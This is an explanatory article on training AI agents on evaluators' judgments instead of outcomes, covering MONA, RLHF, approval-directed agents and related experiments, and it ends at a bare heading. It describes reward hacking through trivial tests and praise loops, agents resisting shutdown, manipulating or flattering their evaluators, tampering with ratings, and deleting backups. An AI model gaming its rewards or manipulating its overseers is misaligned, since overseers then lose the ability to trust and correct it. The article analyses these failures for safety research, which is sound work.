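# Where foresight resides when AI agents are trained on evaluators' judgments instead of outcomes

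## What does it mean to train an agent on judgments instead of outcomes?

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. An agent (the system that makes the choices) acts in an environment, which is everything outside it. The agent may be a chess program, a thermostat or a language model that writes software. After an action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it takes highly rewarded actions more often. In most textbook cases the reward records an outcome, meaning something that happened in the environment, such as a won game or a room at the right temperature. The reward can also record a judgment. In that case a person or another model scores what the agent has just done by how good it seems, before anyone knows how it will turn out.

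The difference matters most when the effects of an action arrive late. Over many attempts, training on eventual outcomes can discover which early actions lead to good results, but when the training signal is a judgment of the present action, somebody must already have anticipated those results and included them in the score. The idea of deliberately building agents this way goes back at least to the approval-directed agents that the researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014, and several later schemes share it. The evaluator (also called the overseer, supervisor or judge) is the person, model or procedure whose judgment becomes the training signal. Approval is the evaluator's score for an action, and it includes whatever the evaluator expects the action to lead to.

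### How training looks ahead

A run of the task from start to finish, such as one game or one trip through a maze, is an episode, and an episode consists of steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on one of these schemes, end a step wherever a reward arrives or the environment responds with something the agent could react to. The rewards of an episode add up to its return. Usually later rewards count for less:

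G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. This gives the agent a mild reason to hurry. When γ is 0, every term after the first is zero, and Murphy calls such an agent completely myopic.

To choose well, an agent needs to estimate the return that each available action leads to. The action value, written Q(s,a), is the expected return after taking action a in situation s and acting well from then on. Many algorithms learn it by working backwards. Suppose the exit of a maze gives a reward of 10, and γ is 0.9. The move that reaches the exit has a value of 10. The move before it earns no reward but leads to a spot where the best move has a value of 10, so its own value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The move before that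 has a value of 8.1, and so on back to the entrance. After enough episodes, the value of a turn near the entrance reflects an exit many moves away, even though nobody told the agent which corridor was promising.

The optimisation horizon is the number of steps of future reward that can influence the training of a present action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the horizon is usually the whole episode. Myopic training cuts it to one step, so only an action's own immediate score reinforces it.

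### Why anyone would reward a judgment

The standard advice is to train agents on outcomes. Sutton and Barto (2018) use chess as an example in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the best-known textbook on reinforcement learning. A program should be rewarded only for winning, not for capturing pieces or controlling the centre, because it might otherwise find a way to capture pieces but lose the game. They write that the reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved."

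Approval breaks this rule because an evaluator who scores an opening move highly for looking useful later is putting the "how" into the reward. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper of the same name, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that people don't generally do this when they do reinforcement learning "properly". They add that people do it implicitly anyway, partly because human knowledge makes it easier to work out which action deserves credit for a later success.

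The textbook's advice is sound when the result is easy to observe and hard to fake, as in chess. It is less helpful for training a chatbot to advise someone about a quarrel with a landlord. Waiting for the quarrel to end would take months, and the outcome would depend on much besides the chatbot's advice. Developers of language models mostly ask people to judge the reply instead.

This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three stages. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between alternative replies and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose method became the template, with 33,000 prompts for the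 reward model and 31,000 for the last stage. An episode is usually one prompt and one reply. The whole reply gets one score, and the reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The horizon is therefore a single step, though developers can also treat a longer conversation as several. Any foresight about landlords in the landlord advice has to come from what the language model had already learned or from what the raters thought would work.

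Lambert also stresses that the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and that training too hard against it gives bad results. Developers usually penalize the agent for drifting far from the model it started as. This limits the damage from a mistaken score but adds no information about the consequences of the agent's actions.

### Reward hacking in one step or several

Farquhar and colleagues define reward hacking as an agent getting a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. Sometimes a single action is enough, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken opinion because raters like agreement. In a multi-step hack, the high return requires at least two steps, none of which would be sufficient alone.

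The multi-step kind gives more reason to worry. There are many more sequences of actions than single actions, so an evaluator has more to check. An early action can also spoil the evaluation of a later one, or lead to situations that no human has faced, where nobody's sense of good and bad is reliable.

A small example shows how such a hack arises. The numbers are invented, but the outline follows an experiment that Farquhar and colleagues ran on a language model. A customer describes in ordinary words the program they want. In the first step, the agent turns the description into tests that specify what the program should return for given inputs, and an evaluator scores the tests. In the second step, the agent writes the program and is scored on the share of its own tests that the program passes. The agent can write thorough tests that cover awkward cases, or trivial ones that are correct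 but that almost any program would pass.

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: evaluator's score for the tests | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Step 2: share of the tests the code passes | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Return (sum of both scores) | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| True quality of the code, which nobody measures in training | 0.6 | 0.2 |

An agent that maximises the total picks the trivial tests, which earn 1.8 against 1.5 for thorough tests. It gives up 0.1 in the first step and gains 0.4 in the second. Discounting doesn't change this choice for any discount factor γ above 0.25, because 0.8 + γ is then larger than 0.9 + 0.6γ, and the discount factors that people use in practice tend to be close to 1. The hack needs both steps, because trivial tests by themselves slightly lower the agent's reward, and careless code by itself would do badly on thorough tests.

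Given the same scores, an agent that maximises each step's own score picks the thorough tests. It considers only the first row of the table when making that choice, where thorough tests score 0.9 and the alternative scores 0.8. In the second step, the agent writes the best code it can against demanding tests and gets 0.6. The measured return falls from 1.8 to 1.5, while the quality of the program triples.

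For this to work, the evaluator did not have to know about the hack or see the code. They only had to score thorough tests above trivial ones, by any margin. To stop the total-maximising agent, they would have had to push the score for trivial tests below 0.5. To know that this was low enough, they would have needed a fair idea of how much the agent could gain in a step that had not happened yet.

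The protection depends on how the designer divides the task into steps. If the agent handed in tests and code together for one combined score, one-step training would again favor 1.8 over 1.5 and produce trivial tests, just as ordinary training does. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make each step no larger than the evaluator can judge accurately.

Suppose the evaluator instead gives the trivial set 0.95, because it checks that every test is correct but doesn't consider what the tests leave out. The one-step agent now picks trivial tests too, since 0.95 is higher than 0.9, and the customer gets a program of quality 0.2. Shortening the horizon doesn't prevent this hack, because it takes only one action. The problem doesn't show in the training figures either, since the tests scored very well and the code passed all of them.

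### Where foresight can sit

In that last version, the evaluator missed that trivial tests let bad code through. Knowledge of a consequence like this can enter training from several sources.

The agent itself can acquire foresight through rewards that training passes back from later steps. Farquhar and colleagues call this foresight-via-optimization, and most of the power of reinforcement learning comes from it. In the example, it worked very well but optimized the wrong quantity, since the agent learned that trivial tests make the second score easy to get. Had the second score been the true quality of the code, the totals would have been 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.0 for trivial ones, and ordinary training would have led the agent to write thorough tests. This would have held even with the evaluator's mistaken 0.95 for trivial tests, because their total would still have been only 0.95 +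 0.2 = 1.15. Training on a trustworthy outcome, where one exists, can therefore correct an evaluator's errors, and one-step training loses that correction.

Foresight can lie in the evaluator's prediction, which Farquhar and colleagues call foresight-via-reward. The evaluator might ask a strict question, whether the tests would help them write the program themselves, or a looser one, whether the tests will be useful to the agent, however it proceeds. The researchers expect the looser question to be the right one in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than making and carrying out your own.

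An evaluator can use a simulator to do part of the predicting. It has a program write code against the proposed tests in a sandbox, then scores the tests by how the episode ends. Playing an episode forward like this is called a rollout. A rollout reveals only what the simulator reproduces, and the score also depends on what the evaluator measures at the end. If the evaluator measures the share of the agent's own tests that the code passes, trivial tests again score highest.

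The evaluator can also wait for the real outcome, for example by delivering the program and asking the customer about it six months later. Nobody has to predict anything in this case, but the feedback is slow and some of the damage may be done by then. If the evaluator lets every episode run to its end in the real environment and credits the first step with the rewards that follow, the training becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, so it loses the benefits of one-step training and brings back the incentive for multi-step hacks.

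Finally, foresight can come from assistants who help the evaluator, such as a research team, a prediction market, or AI systems that argue for and against the tests. They may foresee more than the evaluator, but the evaluator then has to rely on them. For instance, traders betting on the agent's final score could notice that trivial tests lead to a perfect pass rate and bet on a high score, without mentioning that the customer would be unhappy. The evaluator would take the high price as a good sign and approve the tests.

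These arrangements differ in cost, speed and how easily an agent can learn to exploit them during training. For each, we have to ask who must foresee the consequences of the agent's actions, and what happens if nobody does.

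## Is grading actions any different from rewarding outcomes?

Grading actions and rewarding outcomes lead to the same behaviour in one idealised case, where the evaluator knows the true action value of every action in every situation and gives that value as approval. In the maze from the previous section, an agent that always takes the best-scoring move then walks straight to the exit, even though it was trained on one move at a time. Ordinary training on the exit's reward produces the same path, but the agent learns the action values over many episodes instead of relying on an evaluator who already knows them.

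### Turning approval into a reward

The translation also works in the other direction. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, who was arguing against one-step training, pointed out that any approval function has a matching reward function. An approval function M is any rule that gives a score M(s,a) to each action a in each situation s. The matching reward is

r(s,a) = M(s,a) − γ · max M(s′,a′)

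where s′ is the situation that the action leads to, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. In words, the agent receives the approval for its action, minus the discounted value of the best approval it could get next.

An agent that maximises the sum of these rewards behaves just like one that maximises approval one step at a time. The first reward subtracts the highest approval available in the second step. The approval for the second action cancels that deduction in full if the agent takes the most approved action, and otherwise leaves a shortfall. The same happens at each later step, so the return for the episode equals the approval for the first action minus all later shortfalls. The agent therefore maximises its return by taking the action with the highest approval at every step.

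In the tests-and-code example, with γ = 1, the conversion looks like this:

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: approval | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Best approval available in step 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Step 1: converted reward | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Step 2: converted reward (nothing follows, so no deduction) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Return | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Before the conversion, the long-horizon agent preferred trivial tests to thorough ones by 1.8 to 1.5. It now picks thorough tests because the conversion removes in advance any gain from an easy second step.

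Ngo concluded that a short horizon doesn't in itself make behaviour safer, since some long-horizon training setup would favour the same behaviour. That seems right, but the conversion is harder to carry out than to write down. Setting the reward of −0.2 requires knowing that trivial tests make a score of 1.0 available in the next step, which the one-step evaluator didn't need to know. Nobody can search for the maximum score, either, when the possible actions are all the replies a chatbot could write. Ngo granted that the calculation isn't always straightforward, but expected that an evaluator who could produce good approval could also produce a nearly equivalent reward. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who later worked on MONA, asked why anyone would bother. Approval already shows the agent which action deserves credit, and the conversion hides that information, so the agent has to work it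 out again.

The converted reward of 0.3 is still somebody's opinion of a set of tests, adjusted for what comes next, so it isn't a reward for an outcome in the usual sense. An evaluator who is allowed to score only results, such as whether the customer is happy with the program, can't reproduce every approval function this way. And because the formula works for any scores, including random ones, we can't infer from the existence of a matching reward whether real evaluators make worse mistakes when they judge actions or outcomes.

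### How much an error in approval can cost

Real approval will differ from the true action value. Suppose that it's never off by more than some amount ε, in any situation, for any action. Call the best action a, and suppose the agent takes b instead because b has at least as much approval. Then

Q(s,b) ≥ M(s,b) − ε ≥ M(s,a) − ε ≥ Q(s,a) − 2ε

In the worst case the evaluator overrates b by ε and underrates a by ε, so the choice costs at most 2ε if the agent acts perfectly from then on. But the agent follows the same imperfect scores at the next step, and can lose up to 2ε there too, and so on. With discounting, the total loss is at most

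2ε + γ2ε + γ²2ε + … = 2ε/(1−γ)

This result appears in Singh and Yee's *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994). They had in mind agents that estimate their own action values, but the proof doesn't depend on where the estimates come from.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 1/(1−0.99) = 100. If the evaluator's error ε is 0.05, the agent loses at most 0.1/0.01 = 10 of those 100 points. But action values also range from 0 to 100, so an error of 0.05 is only one part in 2,000. If the error is 0.5, the bound reaches 100 and guarantees nothing.

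If a reward function is wrong by at most ε at each step, the return of any course of action is wrong by at most ε/(1−γ), and an agent that optimises the faulty reward loses at most 2ε/(1−γ). The same bound applies when evaluators' predictions of long-run value are wrong by at most ε. But a single reward runs from 0 to 1, while long-run value runs from 0 to 100 when γ = 0.99. An error of 0.05 is one part in 20 on the reward scale and one part in 2,000 on the value scale, so evaluators need to be a hundred times more precise relative to their scale to get the same guarantee.

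In another respect, approval is more forgiving than these numbers suggest. The agent only compares actions within one situation, so an evaluator who adds 30 points to every available action doesn't change which one it prefers. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) gives a further reason why typical losses fall well below the worst case. A small error is likely to swap the ranking of two actions only when they are close in value, and then choosing the wrong one loses little.

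This reassurance fails when the evaluator overlooks a large consequence. An agent might look after a company's servers, with an evaluator who rates every action but one to within 0.05 points. The evaluator gives deleting the old backups a score of 80 because it frees up space, but its true value is 20 because a disk is about to fail. Keeping the backups is worth 75 and scores 75, so the agent deletes them and loses 55 points. Since ε is the largest error on any action, it is now 60, and the bound on the loss is 12,000 points when the most the agent can lose is 100. The bound stays that high however accurate the evaluator is about everything else. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a close relative of this bound as "pessimistic but finite", but a finite bound offers little reassurance when it is so far above the largest possible loss.

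Overrating an action is more dangerous than underrating one because the agent seeks out high scores. If the evaluator underrates a good action, the agent passes it over for the next best one.

Singh and Yee warn that a small loss in discounted return can still mean complete failure at the task. If a goal is worth 1 point and lies 500 steps away, its discounted value at γ = 0.99 is less than 0.01, so an agent that never reaches it loses less than 0.01 in discounted return.

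### Are small mistakes in approval safer?

The worst-case bounds give no reason to prefer approval, so any argument for it has to depend on the kinds of mistakes people actually make. Ngo and Shah disagreed about this in 2020.

Ngo thinks that to train a capable agent, an evaluator has to predict where each action leads and judge how good that would be. This amounts to calculating a reward in one's head and converting it into an action value, so any fault in the evaluator's idea of a good outcome carries over into their approval. Suppose an agent gets a point for every berry it collects. If it is capable enough, it has a reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, because both lead to more berries. Now suppose an evaluator instead approves of each action according to how many berries they expect it to lead to. If they predict well, they will also give high approval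 to gathering resources and resisting shutdown.

Shah agreed that somebody has to make the predictions, since nobody can wait a hundred years before giving feedback on an action. But he thinks that small errors in a reward can make a catastrophe the best-rewarded result, while small errors in approval rarely do. His example was a boat in a racing game that was supposed to win the race but was rewarded for the game's points, and learned to go round in circles collecting them. A person scoring the boat's moves would not have approved of the circles. Similarly, a person who saw the berry agent trying to take over the world would disapprove, however many berries they expected to follow.

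Ngo replied that the same person could have penalised the agent through an ordinary reward. If the evaluator notices bad behaviour equally well in both cases, it is unclear why approval should be safer. Shah mostly accepted this, and said his point would in that case be that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards. The boat example is then evidence for having an attentive human in the loop, but not clearly for a one-step horizon. Ngo doubted that people would keep this advantage when an agent has to find new strategies, since we can often recognise a good result without knowing how good the moves that led to it were.

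Alex Turner, who studies why agents seek power, defended approval differently, by comparing two agents. One maximises an imperfect measure of whether Turner has a fun day, and the other maximises Turner's approval of actions that look likely to lead to a fun adventure. The first agent could choose a dangerous plan just because it ends in a state that scores very highly, whereas the second would need each step of the plan to score well on its own. Many more or less independent judgments would then have to add up to a dangerous policy, which Turner thought possible but was not convinced would happen.

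Ngo answered that the judgments aren't independent, because the same person applies the same standard every time. If they believe more power for the agent would make the adventure more fun, they will approve every step that gains it. He gave the example of an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the evaluator tries to predict the rest of the book. If their prediction is detailed enough, it will include the propaganda, which may win them over and lead them to give the first paragraph a higher score.

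Turner's argument offers less protection the more the evaluator's errors are correlated. Suppose a dangerous plan needs ten approvals, and the evaluator has a 10% chance of wrongly granting each one. If the mistakes are independent, the plan is approved about once in ten billion attempts. If they all come from one false belief, which the evaluator has a 10% chance of holding, it is approved once in ten. Lapses of attention resemble the independent case, but a gap in knowledge resembles the correlated one, because it leads the evaluator to misjudge related actions repeatedly. Ngo made a similar point when he objected to calling an error small because it affects few situations. A small flaw in how the evaluator forms judgments can change many scores.

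Shah traced the disagreement to whether people can approve of an action without estimating how good its consequences are, and Ngo broadly agreed that this was the source. Shah believes they can. Most people reject killing one person to save five with the organs, and he doubts that they reach that judgment by predicting outcomes. He thinks we mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb. Ngo thinks that people naturally judge by results.

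If Shah is right, approval can sometimes prevent a disaster that nobody foresaw. An evaluator with a firm rule against destroying the only copy of anything would have marked down deleting the backups without knowing about the disk. But such rules come from experience, and they help least with the new strategies Ngo has in mind. Shah conceded that an evaluator less capable than the agent would probably have to focus on consequences. He hoped that evaluators could stay ahead of the agent with help from other AI systems.

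### What people's feedback measures

Researchers had already been testing whether people's scores behave like rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone used their TAMER system, in which a person watches an agent and presses one key to praise it and another to scold it. A model learns to predict these scores, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted score. This is one-step training, so the predicted score serves as an action value. Knox and Stone wanted to know what would happen if the agent instead added up the predicted scores over time, as it would with an ordinary reward.

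Knox and Stone expected trouble because people are generous with praise. Of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more praise than scolding in total, and the other gave equal amounts. If an agent can get a little net praise by walking in a circle, then without discounting it can get an unlimited amount by never stopping, whereas reaching the goal ends the episode and the praise. Knox and Stone call this the problem of positive circuits.

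The researchers took the models of 19 trainers from the car task and trained new agents on each with different discount factors. At γ = 1, the agents got the worst possible result for all 19 trainers, and at γ = 0.99 for 18 of them. They watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and all five went in circles, much like the boat. These agents collected more predicted praise than the successful ones.

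The trainers had been working with one-step agents, though, and may have adapted their feedback to them. So in a second experiment, 42 people each trained an agent in a small grid world while it was already using the discount factor being tested. Results again got worse as the discount factor rose. In 35 of the 42 cases, the trainer's feedback created at least one loop that the agent could repeat for a net gain in reward.

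So the same scores that work well one step at a time can fail badly when an agent adds them up. This supports Shah's view that people find approval easier to give. But the failure was partly due to how the tasks ended. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) let the task continue after the agent reached the goal, so that success no longer ended the praise. Agents then learned over long horizons in simple tasks. The problem returned when an agent mainly updated its estimates for situations close to its current one, and Knox and Stone expect such local updating to be more typical of complex problems.

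If feedback isn't a reward, it might be an action value or something relative. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), the paper that Shah cited. Participants had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing the green ones, and rated each move between −50 and 50. The researchers had scripted the dog to behave badly, passably or well for two episodes, depending on the group, and then to take the same passable detour in the third episode for every group.

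The first step of that detour got an average of +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been passable, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. The value of the step, if the dog acts perfectly afterwards, was the same each time. People seem to have been rating whether the dog was doing better or worse than they had come to expect. This resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

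A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the agent's average return from situation s if it behaves as usual, and Q(s,a) is its average return from s if it takes action a first and then behaves as usual.

MacGlashan and colleagues built a training method, COACH, around this idea. One of them used it to teach a small robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. TAMER treats each score as a fixed value for an action, so when the trainer praised a good action less than before, the robot could stop doing it. With COACH, any praise makes the robot more likely to repeat the action. The robot test had only one trainer, who knew the method, so it is weak evidence about people in general. The dog experiment provides little evidence about long-range foresight, because participants could see the whole grid.

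Something similar seems to hold when people compare two pieces of behaviour, as they do in RLHF, instead of scoring one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that people care more about how good the decisions were than about how much reward was collected. Researchers usually assume that people prefer whichever piece collected more reward. Suppose two agents each take two steps and lose 1 point per step, but one heads for the goal and the other walks away from it. Both have a total of −2, yet most of us would prefer the first. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that judging the decisions fits human preferences better than the usual assumption does.

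On this account, a reward model learns from preferences roughly the optimal advantage, meaning how much worse an action is than the best one available. The best action in any situation has an optimal advantage of 0, so when M is the optimal advantage, the deduction in Ngo's formula is always zero, and approval and reward are equal. In the tests-and-code example, if the evaluator scores each action by how far its approval falls below that of the best available action, thorough tests get 0 and trivial tests get −0.1. The best code gets 0 in either case. A long-horizon agent compares totals of 0 and −0.1 and picks thorough tests, as a one-step agent would.

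This would also explain the odd but common practice of training each chatbot reply on its own score even though a conversation has many turns, which amounts to setting γ to 0. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, but makes sense if they are advantages, because an advantage already includes the effect of a reply on the rest of the conversation.

The match is exact only if the learned scores are exact. If the best action in each situation scores slightly above 0, an agent that adds up scores can again raise its total by going in circles. If it scores slightly below 0, the agent has a reason to end the episode early. In 1,080 runs on small simulated grids, Knox and colleagues found that one-step and long-horizon use of the same learned scores gave different results in 75. In 73 of those, the sign of the best available loop's total score predicted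 which would do better. The preferences in these runs came from a formula, not from people.

None of this work shows that people's foresight is accurate. A rater can only compare a reply with what they believe the best reply would achieve. If they wrongly think that withholding rent will win a dispute with a landlord, they will prefer the chatbot that recommends it, and the reward model will record that preference as an advantage.

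## What are approval-directed agents?

An approval-directed agent takes whichever action it expects a particular person to rate highest. Paul Christiano described the idea in December 2014 in *Approval directed agents*, an essay about a human evaluator, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. For each action it could take, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered the action at length. It then takes the action a with the highest expected rating:

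a* = argmax E[R(a)]

Here R(a) is Hugh's rating of action a, and E is the average over the ratings Hugh might give, weighted by how likely Arthur thinks each rating is. The rule contains no goal for the future, so any concern for consequences has to come from Hugh's ratings.

Hugh rarely gives an actual rating. If Arthur had a system that answers questions in ordinary language, it could ask how Hugh would score the action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Christiano also considers a harder case, in which Hugh rates some actions and Arthur learns from these examples to predict the rest. Christiano was less comfortable with this case, though it is the one most like a modern reward model.

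### The lesser of two abilities

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so Christiano concludes that the less capable of the two limits how good the decisions are. Suppose Arthur plays chess and could work out that giving up its queen wins the game nine moves later. If Hugh wouldn't see this even after hours of thought, he would rate the sacrifice badly, and Arthur would play something else. An agent trained on wins could learn to make the sacrifice without anyone understanding it. If Hugh were a grandmaster but Arthur were bad at predicting his ratings, those poor predictions would limit how well Arthur played.

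Christiano gives five reasons why Hugh might still want such an agent. Because the ratings are hypothetical, Hugh can oversee many copies of Arthur while doing something else, so Arthur is useful even if he is only as skilled as Hugh. The imagined Hugh can also think about each decision for much longer than would be worthwhile for the real Hugh.

Hugh can also judge much smaller decisions. Instead of rating chess moves, he might rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to examine next. Even a weak player can often tell that a check is worth examining before a quiet pawn move. A search built from billions of such choices could find the queen sacrifice that Hugh would have missed, and the whole system could then be much smarter than he is.

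The imagined Hugh can have extra resources, such as powerful computers, many assistants or the benefit of hindsight. One Arthur can also help produce the next by advising Hugh while he rates, helping him define a better evaluator, or rating a more powerful successor itself. Christiano's later work on amplification develops this idea by strengthening Hugh with AI assistants.

Most of these measures make Hugh a better judge, but they improve Arthur's decisions only if Arthur can predict what the better judge would say. Imagining too much thought is also risky. Christiano notes that someone who reflects for a very long time might stop caring about the real world or decide that they are living in a simulation, so he prefers to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk.

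### The bridge

If Arthur could predict Hugh perfectly, Hugh could rate the best action 1 and every other action 0, and Arthur would in effect be following instructions. Arthur is usually unsure how Hugh would rate each action, so the size of the ratings matters. In Christiano's example, Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It believes Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will collapse. The table adds a detour and invented ratings to this example.

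| How Hugh rates | Driving, if the bridge holds | Driving, if it collapses | Expected rating for driving | Expected rating for the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for whichever action turns out best, 0 for the other | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| By what was sensible beforehand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By how bad each result would be | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

With the first way of rating, Arthur drives across the bridge. The detour is the best action only if the bridge is about to collapse, so Arthur expects a detour to score 0 in 99 cases out of 100, the same score as a fatal crossing.

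Hugh can fix this by setting aside what he knows about the bridge and judging whether Arthur should cross given Arthur's own evidence. Crossing then earns a high rating only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe. Alternatively, Hugh can rate results by how bad they are, with a small penalty for a wasted hour and a very large one for a collapse. On a scale where a safe crossing scores 1 and a collapse scores 0, the detour has to score above 0.99. If Hugh gave it 0.95, thinking that was a mild penalty, he would send Arthur across.

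Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both. But to judge what was sensible beforehand, Hugh has to know what Arthur knew and which possibilities it was considering. Hindsight makes this harder, because after watching the bridge hold, Hugh will be tempted to give the crossing the highest rating. Christiano adds that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes require Arthur to consult him even if Arthur has predicted his answer correctly, so that Arthur also asks when it is confident but wrong.

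### Do the errors fail gracefully?

Christiano's main argument for safety is that mistakes in setting up such an agent tend to "fail gracefully". If Hugh were apathetic and would judge every proposal superficially, Arthur would do sloppy work, and Hugh would soon notice unless he had approved of actions that hide the problem. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to conceal the error and resist correction. Christiano also thinks that if Arthur turns out to be smarter than Hugh expected, the only downside is that some of its intelligence is wasted.

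In a later essay on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, Christiano extended this argument to what he calls act-based agents, which serve the user's short-term preferences about how to proceed. Besides approval-directed agents, these include imitation learners, which do what the user would tell them to do, and narrow value learners, which do what the user would prefer them to do. A chess player's preferences, for example, range from wanting to castle, to keeping a bishop, to winning the game, to living a fulfilling life, and act-based agents work near the short-term end. Christiano says he doesn't know exactly where in this range the important difference lies.

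He expects these agents to work well enough even if they understand people poorly. An agent needs only a very vague idea of its user to predict that the user would not approve of being killed. If its idea is roughly right, it will also ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which gives the user a chance to correct its remaining misunderstandings.

The drawback is that act-based agents, in Christiano's words, "only have as much foresight as the user". He adds that this is in some sense why they are robust. Arthur doesn't carry out a strange plan if Hugh can't see how it would help him. This rules out the brilliant queen sacrifice, but also a catastrophe that only Arthur could have devised.

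But this protects Hugh only from plans that look pointless or alarming to him. The evaluator who approved of deleting the backups just before a disk failed understood the plan, and its benefit was real. An approval-directed agent would carry it out promptly and would not fail gracefully. Christiano's apathetic Hugh is a favourable case because his mistakes lead to visibly poor work, whereas a specific false belief can produce good work until the disaster.

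Ryan Carey raised a related objection in a comment on the essay. If an agent picks at random from the things people normally do, an action close to a good one is probably good too. But an agent that searches for the highest rating may find a rare action that scores well for the wrong reason, and the result could be catastrophic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, worried that the agent might learn that people approve of whatever maximises some measure of value, get the measure slightly wrong, and conclude that they would approve of something that kills them. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction and easy to recognise. That seems a good answer about killing the user, but less so about the backups, where the agent would correctly predict approval.

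A lot depends on whether users can keep up with their agents. Christiano thinks this may be realistic. Users can get help from other act-based agents or delegate to people they trust, and they could take a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds. He also means the arrangement to be temporary, lasting at most until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it was when he wrote.

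### Approval for approved reasons

An agent that maximises the reported rating will exploit Hugh's mistakes. If some way of presenting bad code would make him misread it as good, the agent has a reason to find it. Christiano proposes making Arthur approval-directed internally as well, so that Arthur chooses what to calculate or investigate next by whether Hugh would approve of that step. Hugh would not approve of a search for errors in his own ratings, so Arthur would not look for the misleading presentation, even though it would score well.

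The agent can't choose every computing step this way, because working out what Hugh would approve of itself takes many small steps. Christiano accepts that the lowest-level steps will follow fixed instructions or rules of thumb, which someone chose because they lead to approved behaviour.

How to train such an agent is less clear. Hugh would give the same rating to an honest programmer and to one that has learned to mislead him if their work looked equally good, so a trainer can't distinguish them by ratings of finished work. In 2014 Christiano thought that searching for agents by their outward behaviour alone would give very crude control over their internal goals. An agent that earned high approval in tests might not seek it elsewhere, just as evolution selected people for reproductive success without making them reliably maximise it. He later became more optimistic that such a search could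 produce approval-directed agents, but thought that whether their internal goals would cause trouble was one of the most important open questions.

### Judging a plan before it changes the judge

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) explains more clearly what approval-direction is meant to prevent. An agent that tries to maximise its future reward has an incentive to wirehead, which means tampering with whatever produces the reward. In Demski's "easy problem", the agent can rewrite its own scoring program. The solution is to score each plan with the current program. A plan to make the program return a million points then scores badly, because the current program gives no points for that.

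The "hard problem" arises when the score depends on what a human likes, because the agent can then manipulate the human instead of the program. Approval-directed agents apply the same solution, with the current human as the judge. Suppose Arthur considers spending a month flattering Hugh until Hugh approves of everything. After that month, Hugh would give the plan the highest score, but today's Hugh would reject it if he understood it.

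One alternative is to penalise each kind of manipulation separately. Demski compares this to teaching an AI to build bridges when it could instead play a video of a bridge in front of its own camera. Designers can train it to reject that trick, but they can't list every other trick in advance. Changing who judges the plan removes the incentive for all such tricks at once, but it is less effective against an action that influences Hugh immediately. Arthur gains nothing from flattering Hugh for a month to raise later ratings, but Hugh might still give today's compliment a high score because he enjoys it.

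*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turns part of this into a training method. In practice, an action can corrupt the rating it receives. Hugh could avoid this by rating every action before the agent takes it, but he would have to be present at every step. In the paper's method, the agent instead independently samples two actions from its current policy, takes one, and is trained only on the approval it requests for the other.

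To see why this helps, suppose Hugh rates honest work 0.8 and pressing a certain button 0.1, but pressing the button adds 5 to the next rating. In ordinary one-step training, pressing the button gets 5.1, so training favors it. Now suppose the agent presses the button half the time, but asks Hugh to rate a separately chosen action. On average, the ratings of both actions rise by 2.5, to 3.3 for work and 2.6 for the button. Work is still rated 0.7 higher, and Hugh doesn't need to know that the button corrupts his ratings.

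In a simulated 3D world, standard agents learned to tamper, but agents trained this way avoided tampering and still did their task well. The proof requires tampering to shift the ratings of all actions equally, so it doesn't cover an agent that persuades Hugh that pressing buttons is admirable. The experiments also used artificial approval that was accurate by design, so they tested whether an agent would corrupt good foresight, not whether a person could supply it. Farquhar and colleagues later developed a modern implementation of the approach, MONA, which combines far-sighted approval with one-step training.

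### Pride as a form of imagined approval

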